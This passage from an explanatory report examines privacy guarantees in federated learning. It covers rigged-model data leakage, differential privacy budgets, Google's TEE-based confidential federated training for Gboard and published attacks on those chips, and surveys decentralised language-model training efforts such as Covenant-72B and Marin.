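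The coordinator can also send everybody the same model, rigged to leak data. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch and colleagues set the weights of the first layer so that each neuron would respond to very few pictures, which makes the division trick work far more often. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that this method recovered about half of a batch of 100 pictures. They recovered 98 per cent of a batch of 300 photographs by combining their own way of rigging the neurons with repeated subtraction.

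Phones could detect some of this. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends checking that all clients received the same model. That would defeat the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, but not a model rigged identically for everyone. Valadi and colleagues cite studies in which clients could spot rigged models from oddities in the models or their updates. But these checks have to run on the phone, and the coordinator usually writes the program that runs there.

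None of these researchers reports that a company has attacked its own users in this way. Protection against an honest-but-curious company also covers some of the likelier dangers, such as a leak or a change of policy about records the company has already stored. It does not protect users if the company decides to cheat or a government orders the company to change its code. Google has since turned to trusted execution environments (TEEs), partly in the hope of making such changes detectable.

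### What differential privacy promises

Even a correctly computed total can expose someone. For instance, if only one person in a round typed an unusual word, the finished model might suggest that word to strangers. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one person can affect the result.

The usual method has two steps. The first, clipping, shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size. If the limit in the three-phone example is 8, the updates become 5, 7 and 8, and no single person can change the total of 20 by more than 8. The second step adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. Both steps are necessary. Shrikanth and colleagues found that clipping alone did not reduce the number of sentences they recovered, whereas every level of noise they tried reduced it to zero.

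Formally, a training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's contribution, and for any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ (delta) are both 0, the results are equally likely whether or not a person took part, so nobody can learn anything about that person from the results. Google counts everything a user typed as that user's contribution, which gives a stronger guarantee than protecting each sentence separately.

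$\delta$ is an allowance for cases in which the limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each person's messages with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. With $\delta$ at one in a million, such a procedure would expose, on average, about eight of the 8.5 million people whose phones trained the Japanese model. At $10^{-10}$, the value Google uses, the average is less than 0.001.

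Engineers often keep count with a related measure called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), whose budget is $\rho$ (rho). It suits training in rounds because the budgets simply add up. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 16, twice the clipping limit, one round costs a person $8^2/(2 \times 16^2) = 0.125$, and ten rounds with the same person cost 1.25. This is why Google limits how often a phone takes part in training. A simple formula converts the result back:

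$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Noise of this size would make a total of 20 useless. If 6,500 phones sent similar updates, the total would be about 45,000, and the same noise would change it by less than 0.1 per cent. Strong differential privacy therefore distorts the results much less for a company with millions of users than for ten hospitals. Zhang and colleagues also found it hard to keep a model useful when few people were available to train it. Requiring strong guarantees from everyone would protect patients, but it could also favour the largest coordinators.

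### Reading Google's figures

According to Daly and colleagues, Google's thirty-odd Gboard models have privacy budgets from 0.994 to 13.69 with $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$, corresponding to values of $\rho$ from 0.0144 to 1.86. The simple formula converts those two values of $\rho$ to budgets of 1.17 and 14.95. Google's figures are a little lower, presumably because it used a more exact conversion.

Suppose someone studies a finished model to find out whether Dana's messages helped to train it, and beforehand puts the chance at 1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 99. Apart from the allowance for $\delta$, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

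| Privacy budget | Largest factor | Highest chance after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.994 | $e^{0.994} \approx 2.7$ | 2.7 per cent |
| 13.69 | $e^{13.69} \approx 880{,}000$ | 99.99 per cent |

With the first budget, Dana can be confident that the model reveals almost nothing about whether she took part. With the second, an attacker could become nearly certain. That is the worst case, which includes an attacker who knows everybody else's data. In practice nobody may be able to tell whether she took part, but her protection would have to come from something other than the mathematical guarantee.

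Small changes in the budget greatly change the worst-case factor. Zhang and colleagues report that the American English model of June 2023 had a $\rho$ of 0.25, down from 1.31 for the previous model, and worked just as well. By the simple formula, $\varepsilon$ fell from about 12.3 to 5.0, and the worst-case factor from roughly 220,000 to 160. A company could describe either model as using differential privacy, so that description alone does not show how strong the protection is.

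The protection also depends on who adds the noise. For the thirty-odd models, Google's server adds it after the updates have arrived. This protects people from anyone who examines the finished model, but not from Google, which has the totals before the noise is added. Phones can instead each add a little noise, so that secure aggregation reveals only a noisy total. Zhang and colleagues say that this gives some protection even against a malicious server. That protection is weak, because Daly and colleagues say that the noise from one phone is typically too small to give a meaningful guarantee, and a Sybil attack leaves a phone's update protected only by its own noise.

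A phone that adds enough noise to protect its user's data makes the model much worse. Suliman and Leith added noise to individual updates and could often still recover the words, because the biases of words the person had typed stood out from the random changes. Adding enough noise at the end of training to make the reconstructed sentences worthless also made the model worthless. Noise was a better defense in tests by Shrikanth and colleagues, but their attack depends on finding exact matches inside a sum, which noise easily disrupts. An attacker who expected noise might do better.

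### What auditing adds

The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, which holds only if the engineers have programmed it correctly. Auditors can test the finished model directly. They plant invented phrases in some of the training data, then check whether the model assigns them a higher probability than similar phrases left out of training.

The test also gives a minimum value of $\varepsilon$ to compare with the stated budget. Suppose an auditor correctly identifies half of the planted phrases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A phrase that was in the data is then 50 times as likely to be flagged, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. If the company had promised 0.994 for each phrase, something would be wrong with its program, while a promise of 13.69 would be consistent with the result, though users might still object to that much leakage.

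Auditing can show that a model leaks but cannot prove that it is safe, because someone may later find a better test. Daly and colleagues say that Google trained Android's text-selection models with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee and checked them only by auditing. An audit of the model also doesn't measure what the coordinator saw during training, which secure aggregation is meant to limit.

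The table shows what each combination protects. Every combination also depends on the program that runs on the phone or at the hospital, and on a consumer phone the coordinator usually supplies that program.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging alone | The raw examples, unless the updates give them away | Anyone who sees only what reaches the server | The coordinator, not to study individual updates |
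| Secure aggregation | Each person's update, but not the total | An honest-but-curious coordinator | The coordinator, to use real clients and send them all the same unaltered model; enough of the other clients, to follow the protocol |
| Noise added by the coordinator | One person's effect on the finished model | Anyone who uses or examines the model | The coordinator, to add the noise and not to study the updates first |
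| Secure aggregation, with noise added by the coordinator | Each person's update, and one person's effect on the finished model | An honest-but-curious coordinator, for the update; the model's users, for the effect | The coordinator, to follow the protocol and add the noise, since it still sees exact totals |
| Secure aggregation, with a little noise added by each phone | Each person's update and, if there is enough noise overall, one person's effect on the total | An honest-but-curious coordinator and the model's users | The coordinator, not to add fake phones; enough real phones, to add their share of noise |
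| Enough noise on each phone to protect it alone | Most of what an update reveals about its owner, at a high cost in accuracy | Everyone, including a malicious coordinator | Nobody beyond the supplier of the phone's software |

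## Whether outsiders can check the promises once data is uploaded to secure hardware

Users of Google's older system had to trust the company about what its servers did, including whether they added the noise that its privacy budgets depended on. In 2024 Daly and colleagues conceded that federated systems provided "little in the way of verifiability of server-side computations".

Google's answer is a design it calls confidential federated computation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed running every server program that opens people's data inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) and publishing the code that determines how private the results are. Phones would upload data only after checking what would happen to it. Google first used the design for statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin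 and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, so that Google learns roughly how common each topic is. The system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026 uses the same central components to train Gboard's language models.

### From the phone to the trained model

A phone needs to check which program a distant server is running, and it does so using a signed statement from the server's processor, called an attestation. When a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside it, a number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The processor then signs the fingerprint with its own secret key, which its maker has certified.

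Outsiders can learn little from a fingerprint alone, so Google publishes the source code and sets up the build so that anyone who compiles it gets the same fingerprint. Google also records the fingerprints in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but nobody can secretly edit. Training a Gboard model then takes six steps.

1. Google writes a training program and embeds it in an access policy, a file that also specifies the exact software that may run the program. Google signs the policy and publishes it in the log.
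2. A phone whose owner has not opted out selects the data that the task needs.
3. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs. Before using the key, the phone checks the service's attestation and confirms that the log contains both the service's software and the access policy.
4. The phone encrypts its data, binds the policy to it cryptographically and uploads the result to ordinary storage. Its part in the training is then over.
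5. Some days later, Google starts the program in a TEE, which sends its own attestation to the key service. The service releases the decryption keys only if the software and the program match the policy bound to the data.
6. The program trains the model inside the TEE, passing some of the work to other TEEs that it has checked. It limits each upload's influence, adds noise and releases the noisy model to Google.

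The log makes it hard to single anyone out. Google could try to read one person's messages by writing a program that releases them and sending the matching policy only to that person's phone. But the phone would reject the policy unless it was in the log, where anyone could read it.

The key service also records what each program has released, because noise protects people only if the coordinator cannot repeat a computation with fresh noise. In the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 16 hid a total of 20. The average of 100 such results would typically be off by only 1.6. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state it saved after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then produce a second noisy copy of a model that Google already has.

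This design also deals with the Sybil attack. Google could still surround phone A with fake devices, but the program adds its noise before anyone sees a total. Google would receive phone A's update, 5, plus or minus about 16. How well this hides the 5 depends on the privacy budget, but no longer on the other phones being real.

### Better models for a smaller privacy budget

The old system trained the Japanese model on data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones. Another 6.5 million received work but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

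Each of the two versions of the Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round, for a total of 19.5 million. That is an average of 2.3 contributions per phone across 8.5 million phones, or 1.1 per upload across 17.8 million uploads. People who charge their phones at popular hours no longer have less influence on the model.

Using each person's data less often also reduces privacy loss. Training an English model took 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each, or 32.5 million in total, drawn from 11.8 million uploads. The program could spread these contributions evenly, so it used no upload more than three times and left at least 1,822 rounds between uses. In the old system, where phones took part when they were available, one phone could have contributed eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. The old system would have needed nearly twice as much noise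 to meet the same privacy budget, a zCDP of 0.232.

Google then tested English models from the new system in the keyboard, giving each version to 3.5 million phones. The best one did about as well as the existing model on typing speed and on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions.

| | Existing model, old system | Best model, new system |
|---|---|---|
| Budget as zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
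| Budget as epsilon, with delta at $10^{-10}$ | about 8.3 | about 4.7 |
| Largest factor by which the model can shift the odds | about 4,100 | about 106 |
| Highest chance that Dana took part, for someone who began at 1 per cent | 98 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The epsilon figures come from the simple conversion formula, so Google's own figures would be slightly lower. Google adjusted the 0.641 figure so that both budgets use the same accounting method.

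The improvement is large, but a worst case of 52 per cent is still far above 1 per cent. Each budget also covers only one model. Someone whose data helped to train five such models would have a total zCDP of 1.075, which converts to an epsilon of about 11. Google has trained only small models this way, with up to 10 million parameters, and larger ones will probably need graphics chips that can also work inside a TEE.

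Outsiders can verify less than the table reports. In the sample policy that Daly and colleagues print, the program stops if its privacy budget would exceed a zCDP of 0.58, an epsilon of about 7.9. A training run may stay well below that limit, but the published program guarantees only the limit.

### Google now stores what people typed

The drawback is that Google's servers now store the training data itself, in encrypted form, so the promise of privacy depends on Google being unable to read the data rather than not having it.

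A thief who copied the stored uploads, or police who obtained them with a warrant, would get unreadable files. But someone who gets past the new protections obtains the original text, which reveals more than an update did under the old system. From an update, researchers could list the words a person had typed and sometimes rebuild the sentences.

The key service is meant to erase its keys on a schedule, after which even the approved program cannot open the uploaded data. Daly and colleagues use 30 days as an example. However, a TEE has no trustworthy clock and relies on the time that the operator's machine gives it. A phone refuses to upload if that time is badly wrong, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could give the service out-of-date times after the upload and keep the data readable for longer than promised.

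As of March 2025, when Eichner and colleagues revised their paper, phone owners could not shorten the period themselves either. The paper lists deletion on request as future work. One obstacle is that the key service would have to confirm that a request came from the phone that sent the data, so phones would need some lasting identity, which is undesirable in a private system. Google's engineers proposed two safeguards in 2024, immediate withdrawal or early expiry. Only early expiry exists so far, and outsiders cannot verify it.

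### Whom a user still has to trust

Outsiders must first trust the chip's maker, because attestation depends on the maker's certificates. A maker that certified a fake chip could make any program look approved. Cheu and colleagues explicitly assume that the hardware manufacturer and the company running the system are independent and do not collude. Eichner and colleagues argue that the design is strong because a breach requires both a hardware failure and an operator who exploits it. In the old system, a dishonest operator could cause a breach without any hardware failure.

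The publisher of the phone app, which for Gboard is Google, matters just as much, because the phone's checks are part of the app's code. A version of Gboard that skipped them could send any data anywhere. Eichner and colleagues explain that phones rarely have TEEs suitable for this purpose, and that apps may be proprietary or impossible for outsiders to rebuild exactly. Google therefore publishes the source code of the component that does the checking. *Log details* describes a public log that Google keeps for its own applications. If such a log covers Gboard, users could use it to check that they have the same app as everyone else, but not what the app does.

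The transparency log for training also depends on an honest operator. Google uses Rekor, which an independent non-profit organisation runs. The operator could give a phone a false proof that an entry is public, but this would be useful only if the operator cooperated with Google.

Phones accept any access policy that Google has signed and logged, and the log does not prevent a harmful one. If Google published a program that released everyone's messages without noise, the phones would upload their data, and outsiders would have to notice the entry and report it. According to Transparency.dev, Google's researchers presented the general idea at a summit on such logs and described a developer's signed statement as a set of claims that should be "falsifiable". The developer vouches for its own software, and the system relies on the threat of exposure to deter it from making false claims.

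Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones also require an independent auditor's signature. Google's production system did not use such a signature in March 2025. Adding one would help prevent abuse rather than only reveal it, and would require no new cryptography.

### What the log leaves out

Google's published program can load secret code while it runs. Companies often want to keep part of their method confidential, and Eichner and colleagues feared that requiring them to publish everything would deter them from using the system. The system therefore allows secret code, but only if it handles one person's data at a time and keeps nothing from one person to the next. The public part of the program then limits the secret code's output and adds noise to it. Differential privacy holds for any input, so the privacy budget is the same whatever the secret code does.

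Suppose the secret code reads each person's text and returns a number between 0 and 8, and the public program sums the numbers and adds noise. The number might count emoji, or it might count phrases people use when looking for a new job. Anyone reading the log could confirm that the total reveals little about any one person, but could not tell which of these Google was counting.

Google's analytics system works much like this. When a job starts, the operator supplies the instruction for the language model that sorts the transcripts, and the access policy does not include that instruction. Cheu and colleagues are right that even an instruction written to single out one person would fail because of the noise. But critics of federated learning worry mainly about the purpose of a computation and its effects on groups, and here the operator can keep the purpose secret. Gboard's training program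 is public, which makes it easier to judge, although the operator can still supply settings and secret per-user code while it runs.

The same analytics system treats each upload as a separate person in its privacy accounting, so someone whose phone uploads every week uses a new privacy budget each time. Cheu and colleagues planned to let the system group uploads by person, which would require an identifier inside the encrypted part of the data.

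Besides the final model, the operator can see which uploads the program uses in each round of Gboard's training, though not what they contain. It can also observe the size of encrypted files, how long each step takes and which parts of memory a program uses, indirect clues that security researchers call side channels. For instance, if a program takes longer to process longer messages, its running time reveals something about how much a person wrote. Cheu and colleagues say that their system does not yet protect against these leaks, and Eichner and colleagues add that secret code probably makes them easier to exploit.

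### Who has read the log

When Google announced the training system in October 2026, Daly and colleagues called its privacy guarantees "externally verifiable". In their paper, they explain how an auditor could follow the log to the source code and confirm the privacy budget, but they do not report that anyone has done so.

Checking the promises would take serious work. The sample policy lists fingerprints for the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the rest of the operating system and the program's container, and a second set for the machines that share the work. Google kept the firmware small enough for one expert to read in full. Eichner and colleagues also describe a faster option that includes Linux, which no one person could review, though many people have studied it.

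The security company NCC Group reviewed a related system, Private AI Compute, which lets phones use AI models on Google's servers. NCC Group's *Google Private AI Compute Review*, done with documentation and support from Google, covered the system's attestation, encryption and transparency log. In the full report, NCC Group (2025) noted limits to its coverage of several components, including the log, but considered the coverage reasonable overall. The review shows that Google will open such systems to paid professionals, but it contains no information about the programs that train on Gboard users' typing.

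Few users will check for themselves, but a public log may reassure them anyway. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) includes a study in which people felt more comfortable sharing data when a system was more transparent, but had misconceptions about what the transparency meant. Users can reasonably rely on experts to check, as they do for the safety of lifts, but they need to know that an expert has done so.

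### Flaws in the chips

Everything so far assumes that TEEs work, but researchers broke them repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Their targets included AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two technologies Google's system uses.

Some attacks need only software, but the attacker has to control the host, the machine's basic software outside the TEE, as the company that runs the data centre does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a team at ETH Zurich showed in April 2026 that a malicious host could read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP, and forge attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026), by researchers at the same university, describes a separate flaw with the same consequences. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the Mior attack reached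 protected memory in all 1,000 attempts on the one type of processor the team tested. The Skyfall attack, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected test machine.

Forged attestation would be especially harmful in Google's design, because the key service releases keys to programs based on their attestation. A malicious program that passed for an approved one could obtain the keys to every upload whose policy allows the approved program.

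AMD treated Mior and Skyfall as flaws to fix. It listed updates for both dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Google's access policies can help because the sample policy sets a minimum version for AMD's security firmware, so a machine without a required fix would receive no keys.

That safeguard relies on chips reporting their version accurately. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors derives its signing keys. An attacker who has this secret can forge reports for any firmware version, including fully updated ones. AMD replied that one of its experts did not believe "any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. The reply is unsatisfying because the version check was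 meant to keep old flaws from undermining new software. The result matters for Google's system only if the key service or the phones accept chips of that generation.

Other attacks require physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small circuit board that makes a server's memory lose selected changes, so the processor keeps using old data. The board interferes with protected machines on both Intel and AMD hardware, and on Intel's TDX it can forge attestation. The parts cost $159, not counting labour and research, and an attacker can install it in minutes. One of the researchers works at Google.

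AMD usually answers that physical attacks fall outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. It gave this reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for not planning a fix for an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* it said the same about another physical attack, but released fixes in December 2025 as an extra precaution. Eichner and colleagues at Google likewise excluded physical attacks from their guarantees, because such attacks were very sophisticated and had no known remedy. They also excluded side channels and processor flaws, and said the first version was not fully robust against a malicious data centre operator where such flaws exist.

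AMD can reasonably say that it never promised protection against physical tampering. But a Gboard user wants protection from Google, which owns the data centre, as well as from its staff and anyone who can give it orders. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians with access to the server racks and compulsion by law enforcement among the ways an attacker could reach a machine. The $159 board also weakens the argument that such attacks are too sophisticated to worry about.

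Even on sound hardware, attestation also has the limit that it identifies a program but not where it runs. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with a secure internet connection. A phone could verify a legitimate server and then send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages was among those affected. The result does not automatically apply to Google's training system, because there the phone encrypts its data with a key that comes with the key service's attestation.

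### Whether the privacy claim is now weaker or stronger

Someone who valued federated learning because data never left the phone can fairly say that Google has kept the name but given up the main point. The old promise was simple and did not depend on another company's chip. People now have to trust that their typing is safe on Google's servers, which depends on processors that researchers have broken several times this year and on somebody reading a public log.

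Google's engineers can answer that the old system's guarantee was weaker than it sounded. Model updates revealed users' words, and Google could have started studying those updates by changing programs on its own servers, without any outsider knowing. To do the same in the new system, it would have to publish the change, tamper with the app or break the hardware's security. The new system's finished models also reveal less about the people whose data trained them.

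Whether the new system protects users better depends on whom they fear. It protects better against the company quietly changing what it does with the data, and against curious employees. Those dangers are probably more common for a keyboard user, so the promise is now stronger for most people, as long as competent outsiders read the log. The promise is weaker against an attacker who can get into Google's machines and break a TEE, because that attacker could now get the text itself from everyone who had uploaded it under the same policy. A journalist who worries about a government with that kind of access has more reason to opt out now than when the phone sent only updates.

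## Whether training can do without a central coordinator

Secure hardware lets outsiders check part of what Google does with people's typing, but Google still chooses the task, writes the program and keeps the model. Some researchers and companies therefore think power over AI will spread only if several parties share the coordinator's job or nobody has it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that training spread over many owners' machines could "change the political economy of AI". He meant that the frontier might pass from a few companies with enormous amounts of computing to "a larger federated collective", though he thought the technique was still a long way from achieving this.

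"Decentralised" can describe the data, the computing or the decisions, and a project can spread some of these without the others. Gboard's older system spread the data and much of the computing over millions of phones, while Google made the decisions. Ten hospitals that kept their scans in one shared data centre and voted on every study would centralise the data and computing but share the decisions. Most projects that promise to decentralise large language models spread the computing.

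### Dividing updates among several servers

A group of hospitals or banks has no natural leader, so it often combines its model updates on a rented cloud server, whose operator could study them. In *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (2021), Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM proposed Truda, a system that uses several servers and sends each one only fragments of every update.

The method works because averaging treats each number in a model separately. Suppose hospital A's update is 2, 8, 5, 1 and hospital B's is 4, 6, 7, 3. The hospitals secretly agree to send the third and first numbers, in that order, to server 1, and the fourth and second to server 2. Server 1 receives 5 and 2 from A and 7 and 4 from B, and returns the averages, 6 and 3. Server 2 receives 1 and 8 from A and 3 and 6 from B, and returns 2 and 7. The hospitals put the results back in order and get 3, 7, 6, 2,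 the same result as if one server had averaged everything. They change the order every round.

Gradient inversion, which searches for the training examples that would have produced a given update, needs the whole update in the right order. Cheng and colleagues tried three versions of the attack on Truda, and none could reconstruct the data. Truda added little delay and did not make the trained models less accurate. Each of its servers runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but an attacker who broke into all of them would still need the secret order of the update.

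The order stays secret only if every hospital keeps it secret. Cheng and colleagues assumed that members would not collude, and relied on one more server to check the others and hand out secrets on everyone's behalf. One cloud company could also own all the servers. Truda divides what each server can read, but it does not divide the right to decide, as the separation of powers in a constitution does.

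### Taking turns as the server

A coordinator's server routinely combines the updates and chooses who trains next, but participants can do both jobs themselves. Hospitals tried this in 2021 with swarm learning, a method that a team led from Bonn published in *Nature*. A blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, registered the members and helped them choose one member in each round to merge the models. The team trained models on blood samples and chest X-rays to detect diseases such as leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19, and the merged models did better than models trained at a single site.

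Phones are more numerous and less reliable than hospitals. In earlier peer-to-peer methods, every device trained in every round and averaged its model with those of a few neighbours. The copies remained slightly different, so the models learned more slowly and were less accurate than with a server. *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2025) describes Plexus, which avoids this by having a small group of devices work together in each round.

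Every device keeps a list of all the others. For each round, it combines each device's identifier with the round number and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking code. It then sorts the codes, and the devices whose codes come first train in that round. Since all the devices use the same formula and nearly the same list, they select nearly the same group without asking anyone. The device with the fastest connection in that group combines the updates and sends the new model to the next group.

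Dhasade and colleagues tested Plexus, their peer-to-peer training method, in simulations of up to 1,000 devices learning to classify images. The simulations used the measured speeds of real phones and the delays between servers in 227 cities. Plexus reached a given accuracy 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the best earlier peer-to-peer method. It also sent at least 15.8 times less data and used at least 30.5 times less computing, because most devices are idle in each round. It was about as accurate as ordinary federated learning.

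Plexus has no permanent coordinator during training, but somebody has to choose the model and settings beforehand, and Dhasade and colleagues do not discuss who. They also deliberately did not design Plexus to handle malicious participants. This matters for privacy because in each round one device receives the complete updates of the others in its group. A Gboard user who dislikes trusting Google with updates that reveal typed words may not prefer sending them to a stranger's phone. Someone who joined with many fast machines could collect a large share of the updates, because a fast machine combines them whenever it is in the group. The researchers believe existing privacy techniques could be added to Plexus, but they have not added them.

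### Training language models over the internet

Worries about the concentration of power usually concern large language models. Developers train these mostly on public text, so the scarce resource is computing power rather than access to private data. Some people hope that many owners of processors could pool them over ordinary internet connections.

The main technical obstacle is the speed of internet connections. Processors in a data centre exchange their results after every small batch of text. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI calculated that training a model with 671 billion parameters while exchanging results this often would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections.

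In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces communication between training sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This is close to federated averaging, with data centres in place of phones. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5, and a naive projection suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre for the same result.

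The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, at up to 14 sites. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging their changes to the model. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated worked answers, which the company used to train an existing model to reason better. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

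The largest completed run of this kind is Covenant-72B, described by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026). Their company, Covenant AI, let anyone with the right equipment join without approval. Participants trained for about 20 minutes at a time, then divided their updates into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its rough value and 12 bits for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. Participants added most of what they had not sent to their next update. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds.

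The table compares four such runs. The last column uses a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token of text.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the computers | Calculations, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | 6 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 29 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight suitable chips | 48 |
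| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | The developer, which rented 48 chips | 0.07 |

The largest training run whose size Epoch AI knows is xAI's Grok 4, at about 50,000 on this scale, or roughly a thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B used. Newer frontier models may well have used more. Clark made the same comparison in chips, with about 160 at a time for Covenant-72B and tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, released in 2023. Covenant-72B had trained on about half as much text as Llama 2.

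The gap between decentralised and frontier training runs could shrink. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about five-fold, so decentralised runs would catch up in five or six years if both trends lasted. It doubts the trends will last, because volunteers and cryptocurrency networks have limited computing to offer. Based on the biggest volunteer project so far and on Bitcoin, it estimated that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and it does not expect them to catch up this decade.

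Open membership also doesn't mean that everyone can afford to join. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that the eight chips each Covenant participant needed cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, a competitor. Its system splits the model itself among the participants, so each needs only one older chip, which rents for about $1.25 an hour. Macrocosmos ran Orion-100B for two days to show that this was possible, and says that training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed the same chips would have reached in one data centre.

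These methods for linking distant machines help a company with many data centres at least as much as they help a group of strangers with one machine each. Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions with 236 times less communication than ordinary training needs, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The paper on Google's method, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), lists McMahan and Ramage, who announced federated learning for Google in 2017, among the advisers and sponsors it thanks.

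### Who chose the data and the recipe

Covenant AI's team made nearly all the decisions that shaped its model. It designed the network, took most of the text from a public collection of web pages, and chose the mix of code, mathematics and other material for the last phase. When fewer participants joined than the plan required, the team lengthened the training schedule, and when progress later stalled, it changed the settings again. The participants could decide whether to join and when to leave.

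The participants took over one of the coordinator's jobs. Each downloaded the others' updates and averaged them itself, so no central server produced the new model. But the team designed a program, called a validator, that tested the updates and chose at most 20 to use in each round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 of the updates were used. The participants were more like paid contractors than partners, although anyone can now download and use the finished model, which Gboard's users cannot do with Google's model.

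The payments came from Bittensor, a network that rewards useful computing with its own cryptocurrency. A dispute there soon showed how much central control remained. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, a month after announcing the model, and its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026). Three people held the keys needed to upgrade the network, and Dare alleged that its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled them and had punished Covenant AI. Steeves replied that he could not cut off anyone's payments and had sold only a small part of his holdings, but he did not respond to the charge about the keys (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

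Defenders of open networks have a good answer in the restart of Covenant AI's three projects. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reports that other participants restarted them from the published code without a central operator. BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers and so has an interest in the story, but the restart matters if it happened as described. Advertising companies could not restart Topics when Google shut it down.

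The successor project, Teutonic, left more decisions to participants, who chose their own data, programs and machines. They competed for 70 days to improve on the current best model, which a challenger replaced only if it predicted text better by a clear margin. The fan site TAO Daily reported that Steeves had promised a model with a trillion parameters, but the one Dendrite Holdings published as *Teutonic-I 10B* in August 2026 has 8.6 billion. After 2,163 contests and 203 replacements, the best model averaged 62.3 per cent on 11 tests, against 57.6 per cent for Covenant-72B, which is eight times the size.

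This is the clearest case of a language model whose training recipe no central party wrote. The competition's rules still set the architecture and the mixture of 12 datasets used to judge the contestants. That mixture changed during the competition, and whoever set it decided what counted as a better model.

Marin, a project of the non-profit laboratory Open Athena, instead makes its decisions publicly and does not spread the computing among strangers. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team has published the design, the data and its prediction of how well the model will do. By the rule of thumb above, the planned run is about five times the size of Covenant-72B's. It depends on computing donated by the family foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker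 Nvidia, as Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Outsiders can see and criticise each choice, but the project relies on one donor for its computing and could lose it.

### Modules that an owner can withdraw

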